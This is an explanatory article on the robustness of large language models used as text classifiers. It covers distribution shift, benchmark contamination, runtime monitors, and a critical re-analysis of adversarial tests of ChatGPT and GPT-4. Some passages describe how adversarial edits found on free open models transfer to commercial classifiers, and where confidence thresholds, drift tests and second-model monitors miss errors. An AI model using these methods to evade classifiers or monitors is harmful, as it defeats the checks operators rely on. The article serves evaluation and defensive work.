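# How robust large language models are as classifiers, and whether they still need runtime monitoring

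## Robustness, distribution shift and runtime monitors explained

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Text classifiers separate spam from legitimate email, label product reviews as positive or negative, and send customer messages to the right department. For years, developers usually built one by training a model on labelled examples of a single task. This produces a specialised classifier, often a fairly small model such as DeBERTa. A large language model (LLM), a general model trained on large amounts of text, can do the same job from written instructions alone. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model receives no labelled examples of the task. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model by training it further on labelled examples.

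Robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps working when its inputs differ from those its developers expected. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) say a robust model should withstand conditions including typing errors, paraphrases, changes in the data and deliberate manipulation. If a classifier may not be robust enough, its operator can add a runtime monitor, a component that tracks the deployed classifier's inputs, outputs or internal signals and raises an alarm or withholds a decision. Now that LLMs do much of the work of specialised classifiers, operators have to decide whether a strong general model still needs a monitor.

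### Four changes a classifier can meet

Suppose an online shop uses a classifier to sort messages into billing, delivery, returns and technical faults. Staff tested it on last year's messages, which are the reference data. New messages from the same source are in-distribution, and messages from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Distribution shift is the general term for a change from in-distribution to OOD data.

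The wording or subject matter may change. If the shop starts selling furniture as well as phones, a complaint about a late sofa is still a delivery message, but it contains words that last year's messages did not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines this case, covariate shift, as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), between training and use, while the probability of each class given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same.

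Class frequencies can also change. After a price rise, billing messages might go from 20% of the total to 50%, even though they read the same as last year's. This is called label shift. P(Y), the distribution of classes, changes, while P(X|Y), the distribution of messages within each class, stays the same. An ambiguous message is now more likely to be about billing than it was before, so the classifier's stated probabilities can be wrong even when it interprets the text correctly.

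Some inputs belong to no listed class. A job application fits none of the shop's four departments, but a classifier with four possible outputs will still return one of them. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a model trained to recognize only cats and dogs. They treat this as semantic shift, in which P(Y|X) changes. Their definition also covers a change of rules, such as the shop reassigning damaged parcels from returns to delivery.

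Finally, someone may create an adversarial example, which is an input altered to make the classifier err without changing the input's correct label. For example, a customer who has noticed that billing questions get the fastest replies could add billing terms to a complaint about a late parcel. Unlike a customer with unusual spelling, an attacker can keep rewording the message until the classifier fails.

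### Average loss and worst-case loss

Researchers express robustness to shift and robustness to attack as two different objectives. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, give a common formulation of each. For distribution shift it is

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}^e} \; \ell[f(x), y]$$

x is an input, y is its correct label, and f(x) is classifier f's answer. The loss ℓ measures how wrong that answer is, and in the simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. 𝒟ᵉ is the data from one environment e, such as one country or one product line. 𝒬 is the distribution of environments, including ones absent from training. Each 𝔼 is an average, first over the messages within an environment and then over environments. ℋ is the set of classifiers being considered, and "min" selects the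 one with the lowest average loss.

For adversarial robustness the objective is

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \; \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \; \ell[f(x + \delta), y]$$

𝒟 is now a single dataset, δ is an alteration to the input, and ε is the largest alteration allowed. For each input, "max" picks the most damaging allowed alteration, and the formula averages over those worst cases. Adding δ to the input makes literal sense for images, because pixels are numbers. For text, researchers instead specify a set of allowed edits, such as misspellings, synonyms or an added distracting sentence.

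A classifier's average error can be far lower than its worst-case error. If a classifier correctly handles 19 of 20 permitted rewordings for each of 100 messages, its accuracy is 95% on rewordings picked at random but zero against an attacker who can try them all, because every message has one rewording that fails. Good results on unfamiliar data therefore do not guarantee robustness to attack. Experiments cannot try every possible edit, so measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a better search might produce a lower figure. Many studies report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but they differ on whether to count only the inputs it got right before the attack.

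### Accuracy under shift and the size of the drop

"More robust" can mean higher accuracy on shifted data or a smaller drop from in-distribution accuracy. The two can rank models in opposite orders, since even a model that guesses at random has no drop. Suppose model A classifies 95% of last year's messages correctly and 85% of the furniture messages, while model B manages 80% and 78%. B's accuracy drops by 2 percentage points and A's by 10, but B still sends 22 of every 100 furniture messages to the wrong department, compared with 15 for A.

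For a shop choosing a classifier, accuracy on the new messages matters more than the drop in accuracy since last year's test. The drop shows how much last year's result overstates this year's performance, so a large one is a reason to monitor even a good model.

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports both measures for 21 language models trained on eight standard text tasks and tested on 15 datasets from other sources. The best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.18 on the original data and 74.62 on the shifted data, a relative loss of about 16%. BART-large ranked fourth by score on the shifted data but sixth by relative loss. Human annotators scored 81.3 on the shifted data, so at least part of the models' shortfall was avoidable.

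### How far test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Models that do better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly for image classification, and tested each on held-out data from its training source and on data from a different source. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that the gap between 98% and 99% is wider than the gap between 50% and 51%. The points fell close to a straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet photos and tested on a later re-creation of the dataset, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. Changing a model's size or training time moved it along the line and rarely off it. However, better models were still less accurate on the new data than on data from their training source.

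Yang and colleagues found a linear relation in most of their text classification tasks too, but some exceptions are severe. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that the relation can even reverse. They found inverse patterns on Camelyon17 and, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets. They attribute this to features that predict the label in one distribution and mislead in another. If nearly all of last year's messages with an order number were about delivery, a classifier gains accuracy by relying on the number. Once the shop asks every customer to include one, relying on it lowers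 accuracy. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models and did not follow each one through its training. In image experiments, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) traces a reversed relation to errors in the training labels combined with misleading features.

A single average over all the unfamiliar data can also hide a subset on which the positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 710 language models that classify online comments as toxic or harmless. Within the 52,823 out-of-distribution comments, they found a subset of 25,000 on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse. They searched for this subset deliberately,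 but chance is an unlikely explanation because they chose it with one group of models and checked it on others, and random subsets kept the positive relation.

Success on one unfamiliar dataset also does not reliably carry over to the next. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 128 examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 96.1% on data from the same source, 86.0% on one OOD dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. Good test accuracy is therefore reasonable evidence about performance under mild shifts but weak evidence about any particular untested change.

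### What counts as unfamiliar to a large language model

All of these experiments compare a model's training source with another source. For most LLMs, only the developer can make that comparison, because the training data is not disclosed. Even if developers disclosed all of it, the volume of text would make it hard to establish that a given kind of message is missing.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they tested ChatGPT in early 2023. They ruled out GLUE, the standard collection of text tasks on which GLUE-X builds, because ChatGPT might have seen all of it in training. They instead used two datasets from 2022, since ChatGPT's training data reportedly ended in 2021, but conceded that similar reviews and medical records could still have been in that data. *LUNA* (2023) notes that test sets chosen by date also soon become outdated as new models appear. Being certain that test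 data is new to a model requires a much more artificial set-up. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small model from scratch on machine-written stories free of typing errors, so that typing errors would be new to it.

*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) says that a general definition of OOD inputs for an LLM is very difficult, if not impossible, but that one is feasible for a specific application, where it can mean inputs irrelevant to the task or far from the normal ones. With such a definition, the shop can compare this month's messages with last year's without knowing anything about the LLM's training. The comparison shows whether the shop's own test results still apply, but not whether the messages are new to the model.

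### How contamination inflates scores

A second problem with undisclosed training data is contamination, in which test examples or close variants of them appear in the training data, so a score partly reflects memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes: developers collect benchmark files along with the rest of the web, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the questions, fine-tuning sets contain similar items, and some practitioners include test items deliberately. Filters that remove exact matches miss paraphrases.

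Contamination can make the label "zero-shot" misleading. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) tested 12 models on 16 classification tasks against the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. Models beat the baseline more often on datasets released before their training data was collected than on those released afterward. On tasks where contamination was impossible, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin. The newer tasks were apparently no harder, since fine-tuned models' accuracy was unrelated to a dataset's release year. The LLMs tested were from the generation of GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do without leaked examples.

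Benchmark leakage has continued. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four recent base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce other questions and answers from the same test sets, including 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, its average score fell from 85.17 to 68.55 and it dropped from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The correction is rough, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway and might have memorised others that it did not reproduce.

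*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure in a controlled experiment. It used 2,048 small programming and database tasks, each with four options and an answer that depended on a private record, so that a model without the record could only guess. One version of each model trained on the records for half of the tasks, and another version trained on the records for the rest. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points on the original tasks and by 3.21 to 10.31 points on paraphrased versions. The sizes of these gains are specific to the artificial tasks. But researchers often build robustness tests by rewording public datasets, and rewording does not remove the advantage of having seen the original.

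The benefit also varies with the task. *DCR* (2025) reports that on LIAR2, a fake-news dataset with six classes, the best models reached only about 45 to 50% accuracy even after deliberate exposure to the test data.

Comparisons between LLMs and specialised classifiers are especially open to this distortion, because users of an LLM usually can't be sure that the test set was kept out of its training data. The developers of a specialised classifier know which labelled examples they used and can keep the test set separate. Contamination can distort the measured drop in either direction. If only the original dataset leaked, the drop on unfamiliar data looks larger than it is, and if the unfamiliar data leaked too, the drop may look smaller. Freshly written test items avoid the problem, and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses them to separate the effects of memorised test data from those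 of superficial cues in a dataset. The shop can use its own private messages from after the model's release in the same way, once staff have labelled a sample.

### Four kinds of runtime monitor

A labelled sample shows how the classifier did on past messages. A monitor works on messages as they arrive, before anyone knows their correct labels, so it has to rely on indirect signs of error.

A confidence threshold uses the probability the classifier gives its answer. The shop might accept every answer with a probability of at least 0.9 and pass the rest to a person. With an LLM, the number can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels, or from a confidence estimate it writes when asked. The method takes almost no extra computation and catches many ambiguous messages, but it misses confident mistakes. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) warns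 that many models make overconfident predictions on OOD inputs, so a job application might be labeled "billing" with a probability of 0.97. A threshold also depends on calibration, which is how closely the classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. According to *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), neural networks are well calibrated only on inputs from the familiar domain, and even then only after their probabilities are corrected.

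An OOD detector scores how much an input differs from the reference data, for instance by its distance from earlier messages in the model's internal representation, as in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023). It does not check whether the answer is right. It has a good chance of catching the job application, but it will also flag the complaint about the late sofa, which a capable LLM may classify easily. It misses mistakes on ordinary-looking messages and may miss an attack that changes only a word or two. It also misses a rise in billing messages, because each one resembles the billing messages already in the reference data.

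A drift test compares a classifier's outputs across two periods. For example, it compares the share of messages classified as billing this week with the share in a reference period, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to be chance. This detects changes in class frequencies without labelled data, but small changes are hard to detect in small samples. If 30% of messages normally concern billing, chance alone moves the daily share by about 1.4 percentage points in a typical sample of 1,000 messages, and by about 6.5 points in a sample of 50. A few job applications a day would be too few to stand out from that variation. An alarm also does not identify the cause. More "billing" labels may mean more billing problems, or a classifier that has begun to mistake returns for billing. The test also misses errors that cancel out, when as many messages are wrongly put in a class as are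 wrongly left out of it. Tamang and colleagues note that the field has no settled best practice for detecting shifts in complex real-world data.

A second classifier can monitor the first by examining the same message, with or without the first classifier's answer. It may repeat the whole task and raise an alarm when the two disagree, or it may look for one kind of problem. A guard model, for example, labels another model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A second classifier can catch a confident error on an ordinary message, which neither a threshold nor an OOD detector is likely to flag. Its value depends on how much the two models' errors differ. Suppose the shop's classifier gets 5 messages in 100 wrong. If the second model gives the same wrong answer on 4 of those 5, disagreement exposes only one error, however accurate the second model is on the other 95. Models with similar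 training data may share many mistakes, and an attacker may find a wording that both models misclassify. The second model's own errors also add false alarms, and two models must process each message.

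## ChatGPT and GPT-4 on adversarial and unfamiliar text, 2023

Whether a classifier needs a monitor depends partly on how often it fails without one. Two early evaluations, both from 2023, measured this for general chatbots used as classifiers. In February, Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT with nine other models, all used zero-shot, on altered and unfamiliar text. Later that year, *DecodingTrust*, by a different group (Wang, Chen and colleagues), compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model series behind the first ChatGPT.

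In both studies, the newest OpenAI model performed best. But ChatGPT led partly because the models it was compared with were weak, and GPT-4 did badly on new examples that researchers had made with small open models. All of these models are now obsolete, but researchers were still using the test sets in 2025 and 2026, so flaws in the test sets still affect what people conclude about newer models.

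### How AdvGLUE and ANLI select their examples

Wang and colleagues took their adversarial examples from two collections, AdvGLUE and ANLI. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built AdvGLUE by altering examples from five GLUE tasks. SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question. RTE and MNLI are natural language inference tasks, which ask whether one text follows from another. MNLI also separates contradictions from unrelated pairs.

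The team used 14 attack methods. Some replace individual words with synonyms or typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Others paraphrase the whole sentence or add a distraction, such as a random web address. The remaining examples come from people or from expert-written templates.

A word-changing attack finds the words that most affect a model's answer, tries replacements, and keeps those that push the model towards a mistake. The AdvGLUE team attacked BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, all trained on the GLUE tasks. They kept only the examples that fooled all three and had no more than 15% of their words changed. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, and the team kept it if at least four chose the original label.

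On SST-2, the attacks succeeded 63% of the time before filtering, but only 6% of the time if just the surviving examples count. According to the paper's abstract, about 90% of examples were lost because their meaning had changed or they misled annotators, but the later breakdown shows that automatic checks removed 60 to 80%. Of the rest, 30 to 40% were dropped because annotators disagreed, and another 20 to 30% because they agreed on a different label. People therefore rejected roughly half of the examples they saw, even though all of these had fooled the models.

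Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used people as the attackers to build ANLI, the dataset in *Adversarial NLI*. A crowd worker received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other workers then checked the label, and the test sets contain only examples where they confirmed that the model was wrong.

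The first round targeted a BERT model. The researchers added the new examples to the training data, switched to a set of RoBERTa models for the second round, and strengthened those again for the third. In the third round they also expanded the passages beyond Wikipedia to include news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides. Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the 1,200 examples from the third round.

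This kind of selection guarantees a bad result for the model under attack. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) notes that BERT scores zero on the first round "by construction". The RoBERTa models targeted in the third round scored 20.4% on it, below the 33% expected from guessing. The same examples may be much easier for a different model. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the example of SWAG, a benchmark that most models did poorly on when it came out but that BERT nearly solved soon afterwards.

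AdvGLUE and ANLI are therefore largely collections of examples that BERT and RoBERTa got wrong. Related models get many of the same examples wrong. ELECTRA was not one of AdvGLUE's targets, yet its average fell from 93.16 on GLUE to 41.69 on AdvGLUE, below RoBERTa's 50.21. The February study tested ChatGPT only on old examples that had fooled other models and did not search for new ones that would fool ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's score is weak evidence of its worst-case performance.

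### Flipkart reviews and DDXPlus diagnoses

To test unfamiliar data, Wang and colleagues used two datasets released after ChatGPT's reported training cutoff. Flipkart contains 205,053 customer reviews from an Indian online shop, each marked positive, neutral or negative. The researchers used the 331 reviews of 150 to 160 characters. DDXPlus contains records of about 1.3 million synthetic patients. The researchers sampled 100, translated them from French, and turned each into a short dialogue between doctor and patient. The model had to choose the diagnosis from about 50 options.

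ChatGPT's training data may have included similar reviews and medical records, so the datasets mostly test whether a model can handle new examples of familiar kinds of text. Most of the shifts an operator would worry about are more severe.

Some of the Flipkart labels also look wrong. Of the five reviews the paper prints as examples, one is labeled "positive" although it calls the product the "worst" and says it smoked and burned. Another is labeled "negative" although it says the item is "working fine" despite a messy box. ChatGPT disagreed with both labels, and both answers counted as errors.

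### What ChatGPT scored

Wang and colleagues report attack success rates for the adversarial sets. Their formula compares answers before and after an attack, but the numbers they report are plain error rates. For example, ChatGPT's 39.9% on SST-2 is 59 mistakes in 148 items. For Flipkart and DDXPlus they report F1, which combines precision (the share of items given a label which should have it) with recall (the share of items that should have a label which were given it). The table shows seven of the ten models, with the number of test items in brackets.

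| Test set | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 | Flan-T5 | BART-L | DeBERTa-L | GPT-J | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (148) | 39.9 | 44.6 | 40.5 | 56.1 | 66.9 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| QQP (78) | 18.0 | 55.1 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 39.7 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| MNLI (121) | 32.2 | 44.6 | 48.8 | 58.7 | 64.5 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| QNLI (148) | 34.5 | 38.5 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 46.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| RTE (81) | 24.7 | 34.6 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 60.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
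| ANLI (1,200) | 55.3 | 62.9 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Flipkart, F1 (331) | 60.6 | 57.3 | 58.3 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| DDXPlus, F1 (100) | 20.2 | 19.6 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

ChatGPT made the fewest errors on all six adversarial sets. On Flipkart it tied with DeBERTa-L, which has 435 million parameters; the paper lists 175 billion for ChatGPT. On DDXPlus, ChatGPT scored 20.2 against DeBERTa-L's 4.5, but text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 0.6 lower. Wang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was more robust than most alternatives but still "far from perfection", as its 40% error rate on a task with two possible answers shows.

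The study has no scores for ChatGPT on the unaltered versions of the AdvGLUE sentences, so it can't show how many of ChatGPT's errors came from the attacks.

### How much of the lead is real

Several of the sets are too small to rank models that score close together. On the 148 SST-2 items, ChatGPT made 59 mistakes and Flan-T5 made 60. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's error rate is about 32% to 48%, and the interval for the difference between the two models runs from about 12 points in ChatGPT's favour to about 10 points in Flan-T5's. Comparing the models item by item could narrow the second interval, but a net difference of one item would still not be evidence that either model is better.

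The claim that ChatGPT came first on every set also depends on which models the table includes. The project's results page, which Microsoft hosts, has an extra row for T0, another model with 11 billion parameters. T0's error rate on SST-2 was 36.5%, or 54 mistakes, which is lower than ChatGPT's.

ANLI is much larger, but ChatGPT's lead there is still uncertain. Its error rate was 2.3 points below BART-L's, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

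Across the five AdvGLUE tasks combined, the percentages work out to about 183 mistakes in 576 items for ChatGPT (32%) and 248 for text-davinci-003 (43%), the next best model in the paper's full table. ChatGPT's lead is 11 points, with an interval from roughly 6 to 17. It was therefore probably better than its rivals on these examples overall, although most of its first places on individual tasks are weak evidence.

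The DDXPlus sample has 100 patients and about 50 possible diagnoses, or about two patients per diagnosis. F1 has no simple confidence interval, but if ChatGPT named the right condition for about 20 of the 100 patients, its true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish ChatGPT from DeBERTa-L but far too wide to distinguish it from the other two OpenAI models.

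The tasks were also unfamiliar to DeBERTa-L and BART-L. Wang and colleagues used versions fine-tuned on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Such a model can classify a review by estimating whether "this review is positive" follows from it. Neither version had any training in sentiment, duplicate questions or diagnosis. A company deploying a specialised classifier would train it on the task first.

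The AdvGLUE paper shows how much that training helps. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained DeBERTa-L on each GLUE task and tested it on AdvGLUE's hidden test set, which is separate from the public items that ChatGPT classified. It scored 57.9% on SST-2 and 79.0% on RTE. In the ChatGPT study, the untrained version scored 33.1% and 39.5%, and ChatGPT scored 60.1% and 75.3%. Across the five tasks, ChatGPT led the untrained DeBERTa-L by 12 to 36 points. Against the trained one, it ranged from 22 points ahead on QQP to 4 behind on RTE. The comparison with the trained model is rough because the test items differ, and that model is still at a disadvantage because the test favors items that closely related models got wrong.

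ANLI allows a similar check on the same 1,200 items. ChatGPT's accuracy was 44.7% with no labelled examples in its prompt. In 2019, Nie and colleagues reported 44.4% for a RoBERTa model and 48.3% for an XLNet model, both fine-tuned on ANLI's training data. ChatGPT thus roughly matched specialised models that were more than three years old.

Another problem is that GPT-J and BLOOM have the same scores, to the decimal, on seven of the eight sets. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and BLOOM has 176 billion, and different organisations trained them on different data. If both models had based their answers on the text of each item, they would be very unlikely to make exactly the same number of mistakes on so many sets.

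GPT-J and BLOOM would get the same scores if both gave one constant answer. ANLI's labels are balanced, so a constant answer is wrong about two thirds of the time, and both models have an error rate of 66.5%. The Flipkart score is also consistent with a constant answer. If the researchers averaged F1 equally over the three labels, a model that answered "positive" to everything would score 28.0 when 72% of the reviews were positive. Flan-T5 has the same figures as these two models on QQP, QNLI and RTE, so it may have given constant answers on those tasks. A copying mistake in the table or the researchers' manual clean-up of some outputs could also explain the matching scores, and only the raw answers could show which explanation is right. In any of these cases, the scores don't measure how GPT-J and BLOOM respond to altered text, and beating them is not evidence of robustness.

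### GPT-4 on old and new adversarial examples

*DecodingTrust* repeated the AdvGLUE test with the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 averaged 67.4%, close to ChatGPT's February score, and GPT-4 averaged 78.2%. The best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard at the time had 65.8%. *DecodingTrust* also measured accuracy on unaltered text. GPT-4 had the smallest drop under attack, at 9.0 points, compared with 11.8 for GPT-3.5 and 26.9 for the leaderboard model.

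They then made a new collection, AdvGLUE++, by running five word-changing attacks against three open chat models, Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, and tested the GPT models on the resulting examples. The attacks used the open models' probabilities to find damaging edits and never had access to GPT-4. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy by task, with GPT-3.5's average alongside. MNLI has two test sets, and the averages count both.

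| Test set | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | GPT-4 average | GPT-3.5 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 69.9 | 92.2 | 70.0 / 68.0 | 80.2 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 67.4 |
| AdvGLUE++, from Alpaca | 77.2 | 23.1 | 65.7 / 61.7 | 57.5 | 48.6 | 55.6 | 49.2 |
| AdvGLUE++, from Vicuna | 84.6 | 68.8 | 47.4 / 31.5 | 76.4 | 45.3 | 59.0 | 50.4 |
| AdvGLUE++, from StableVicuna | 78.6 | 51.0 | 71.4 / 61.9 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 63.3 | 59.7 |

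GPT-4's average score was 15 to 23 points lower on the new collections than on the old one. Examples made by attacking Alpaca-7B with SemAttack fooled GPT-4 89.2% of the time.

The two results are compatible because the collections were built from different models' mistakes. AdvGLUE holds examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, and by 2023 GPT-4 avoided many of those errors. Alpaca-7B is far weaker than GPT-4, but both generate text one word at a time, and some of the edits that mislead Alpaca-7B also mislead GPT-4. An attacker can therefore search for edits on a free model, as many times as necessary, and send only the successful ones to the commercial classifier. A classifier can be vulnerable to this attack even if it scores well on an old adversarial set.

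Part of the fall may come from bad labels, though. GPT-4 was right on 23% of the QQP examples from Alpaca, while random guessing would score about 50%. A score that far below chance means that either the classifier was systematically misled or the labels are wrong. For example, if two questions both ask how to learn French quickly, an attack may replace "French" with "Spanish" in one of them because the two words occur in similar contexts. A careful reader would then answer that the questions differ, but the label still marks them as equivalent, so the test counts that answer as an error.

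Mistakes of this kind were common in the output of similar attacks used to build AdvGLUE, where human annotators threw out roughly half of the examples that the automatic filters had passed. If AdvGLUE++ contains anything like that share of spoiled examples, even a perfect reader would score far below 100% on it. The SST-2 results also suggest that spoiled examples lower the scores. Swapping a word or two seldom turns a good review into a bad one, and GPT-4 did better on all three new SST-2 sets than on the old one.

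### Restyled film reviews

To test the models on unfamiliar text, *DecodingTrust* rewrote the SST-2 sentences in ten styles, from scattered spelling changes to full paraphrases resembling tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible and Romantic poetry. The paraphrasing model produced two versions of each paraphrase style, one by always choosing the most probable next word and another by sometimes choosing a less likely one, which took the text further from the original.

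GPT-4 classified 94.4% of the original sentences correctly, and GPT-3.5 classified 88.7% correctly. Spelling changes hardly affected either model. On the looser biblical version, GPT-4 fell to 83.1% and GPT-3.5 to 63.1%. Averaged over the ten styles, GPT-4 scored about 88% and GPT-3.5 about 75%. In this test, GPT-4 was more accurate on the original sentences, lost less accuracy on the restyled ones, and scored higher in every style.

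Some of the rewriting removed the opinion that a classifier would need to choose the right label. One original sentence calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The stricter poetic version ends "the film's young ladies' view" and contains no judgment of the film, so a classifier could label it correctly only by luck.

### The same tests in 2025 and 2026

Two years later, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, tested a new generation of models on AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ and the restyled reviews. Their AdvGLUE test has 576 items, the same number as the five sets from February 2023 combined, and their percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers on sets of those sizes, so their results can be compared directly with the first ChatGPT's. In the table, the AdvGLUE column pools all 576 items, the AdvGLUE++ column is the mean of the five tasks, and the last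 column is the mean of the ten styles.

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | Restyled SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 68.2 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 54.1 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 75.3 | 57.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.1 | 55.8 | 88.6 |
| Grok 3 | 74.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 | 46.6 | 87.6 |

Judging by the scores alone, models made almost no progress between 2023 and 2025. The 2025 models beat the first ChatGPT by 2 to 7 points on AdvGLUE, except for the small Llama, which scored slightly lower. On AdvGLUE++ and the restyled reviews, the commercial models scored about the same as GPT-4 had in 2023. Progress was this limited even though the public AdvGLUE items had been online since 2021 and later models could have trained on them.

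Scores probably improved so little in two years because the tests left little room for improvement, not because the models had learned little about language. On the restyled reviews, an open model with 8 billion parameters and the largest commercial systems all scored between 86% and 89%, as one would expect if most of the remaining errors were on garbled sentences. AdvGLUE also has a ceiling, since single annotators agreed with the majority vote on its filtered examples 85 to 92% of the time, depending on the task.

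The wording of the question also matters. The first ChatGPT scored 67.8% on MNLI when Wang and colleagues asked whether two sentences were "entailment, neutral or contradiction". GPT-4o scored 50.4% when Deniz and colleagues asked whether the first sentence entails the second, allowing the answers "yes", "maybe" and "no". If the sentences are unrelated, "no" is a reasonable answer to that question, but the test expects "maybe". Grok 3 had the same problem and scored 53.7%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 77.7%.

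The lowest scores in their ranking do not measure classification ability. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 0% on both SST-2 and RTE. Each task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The model's replies probably did not contain a label in the form the scoring program was looking for. This is still a failure for an operator, whose software can't use answers it can't read. But the remedy is to fix the output format, and the result does not show how well the model handles adversarial text.

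ANLI remains a more useful test, at least for small models. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, November 2026) tested six open models on the third round. It reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which is roughly comparable with accuracy when the classes are balanced. With instructions alone, the three smaller models scored 45.5 to 47.0, about level with ChatGPT's 44.7% accuracy in 2023, and the three larger ones scored 60.0 to 61.5. The best result was 66.8, from Gemma 3 27B with 24 worked examples in the prompt. None of the six has more than about 30 billion parameters, so these scores don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

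A current model's score on AdvGLUE or AdvGLUE++ is weak evidence about its robustness, because a low score may reflect bad labels or a misread question, and a high score shows only that the model avoids mistakes that older models made. The online shop would get a better test by attacking its own classifier and having people check that each altered message still belongs in its original department.

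### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the two kinds of robustness rise together. If they did, an operator could test for one and assume the other. The researchers studied three open models, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, and applied two methods that leave the model unchanged. The first, designed against attacks, has the model look for suspicious words, rewrite the input without them, answer, and then check its answer. The second, designed for unfamiliar data, has the model rewrite the input to resemble a few given examples. The researchers tried both methods on AdvGLUE++ and a benchmark of altered instructions, and then on samples from Flipkart and DDXPlus.

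The results were mixed. The method against attacks cut the 13-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on altered instructions from 77% to 58%, but raised it on Flipkart from 76% to 81%. With Mixtral, the same method helped on altered instructions (80% to 86%) and on both unfamiliar sets, but slightly hurt on AdvGLUE++. Rewriting by example raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 44% to 52% on AdvGLUE++ and lowered it from 71% to 67% on Flipkart. One reason may be that, as the researchers noticed, the models tended to make sentences more neutral or positive when rewriting them, which is a serious fault when the task is to judge sentiment.

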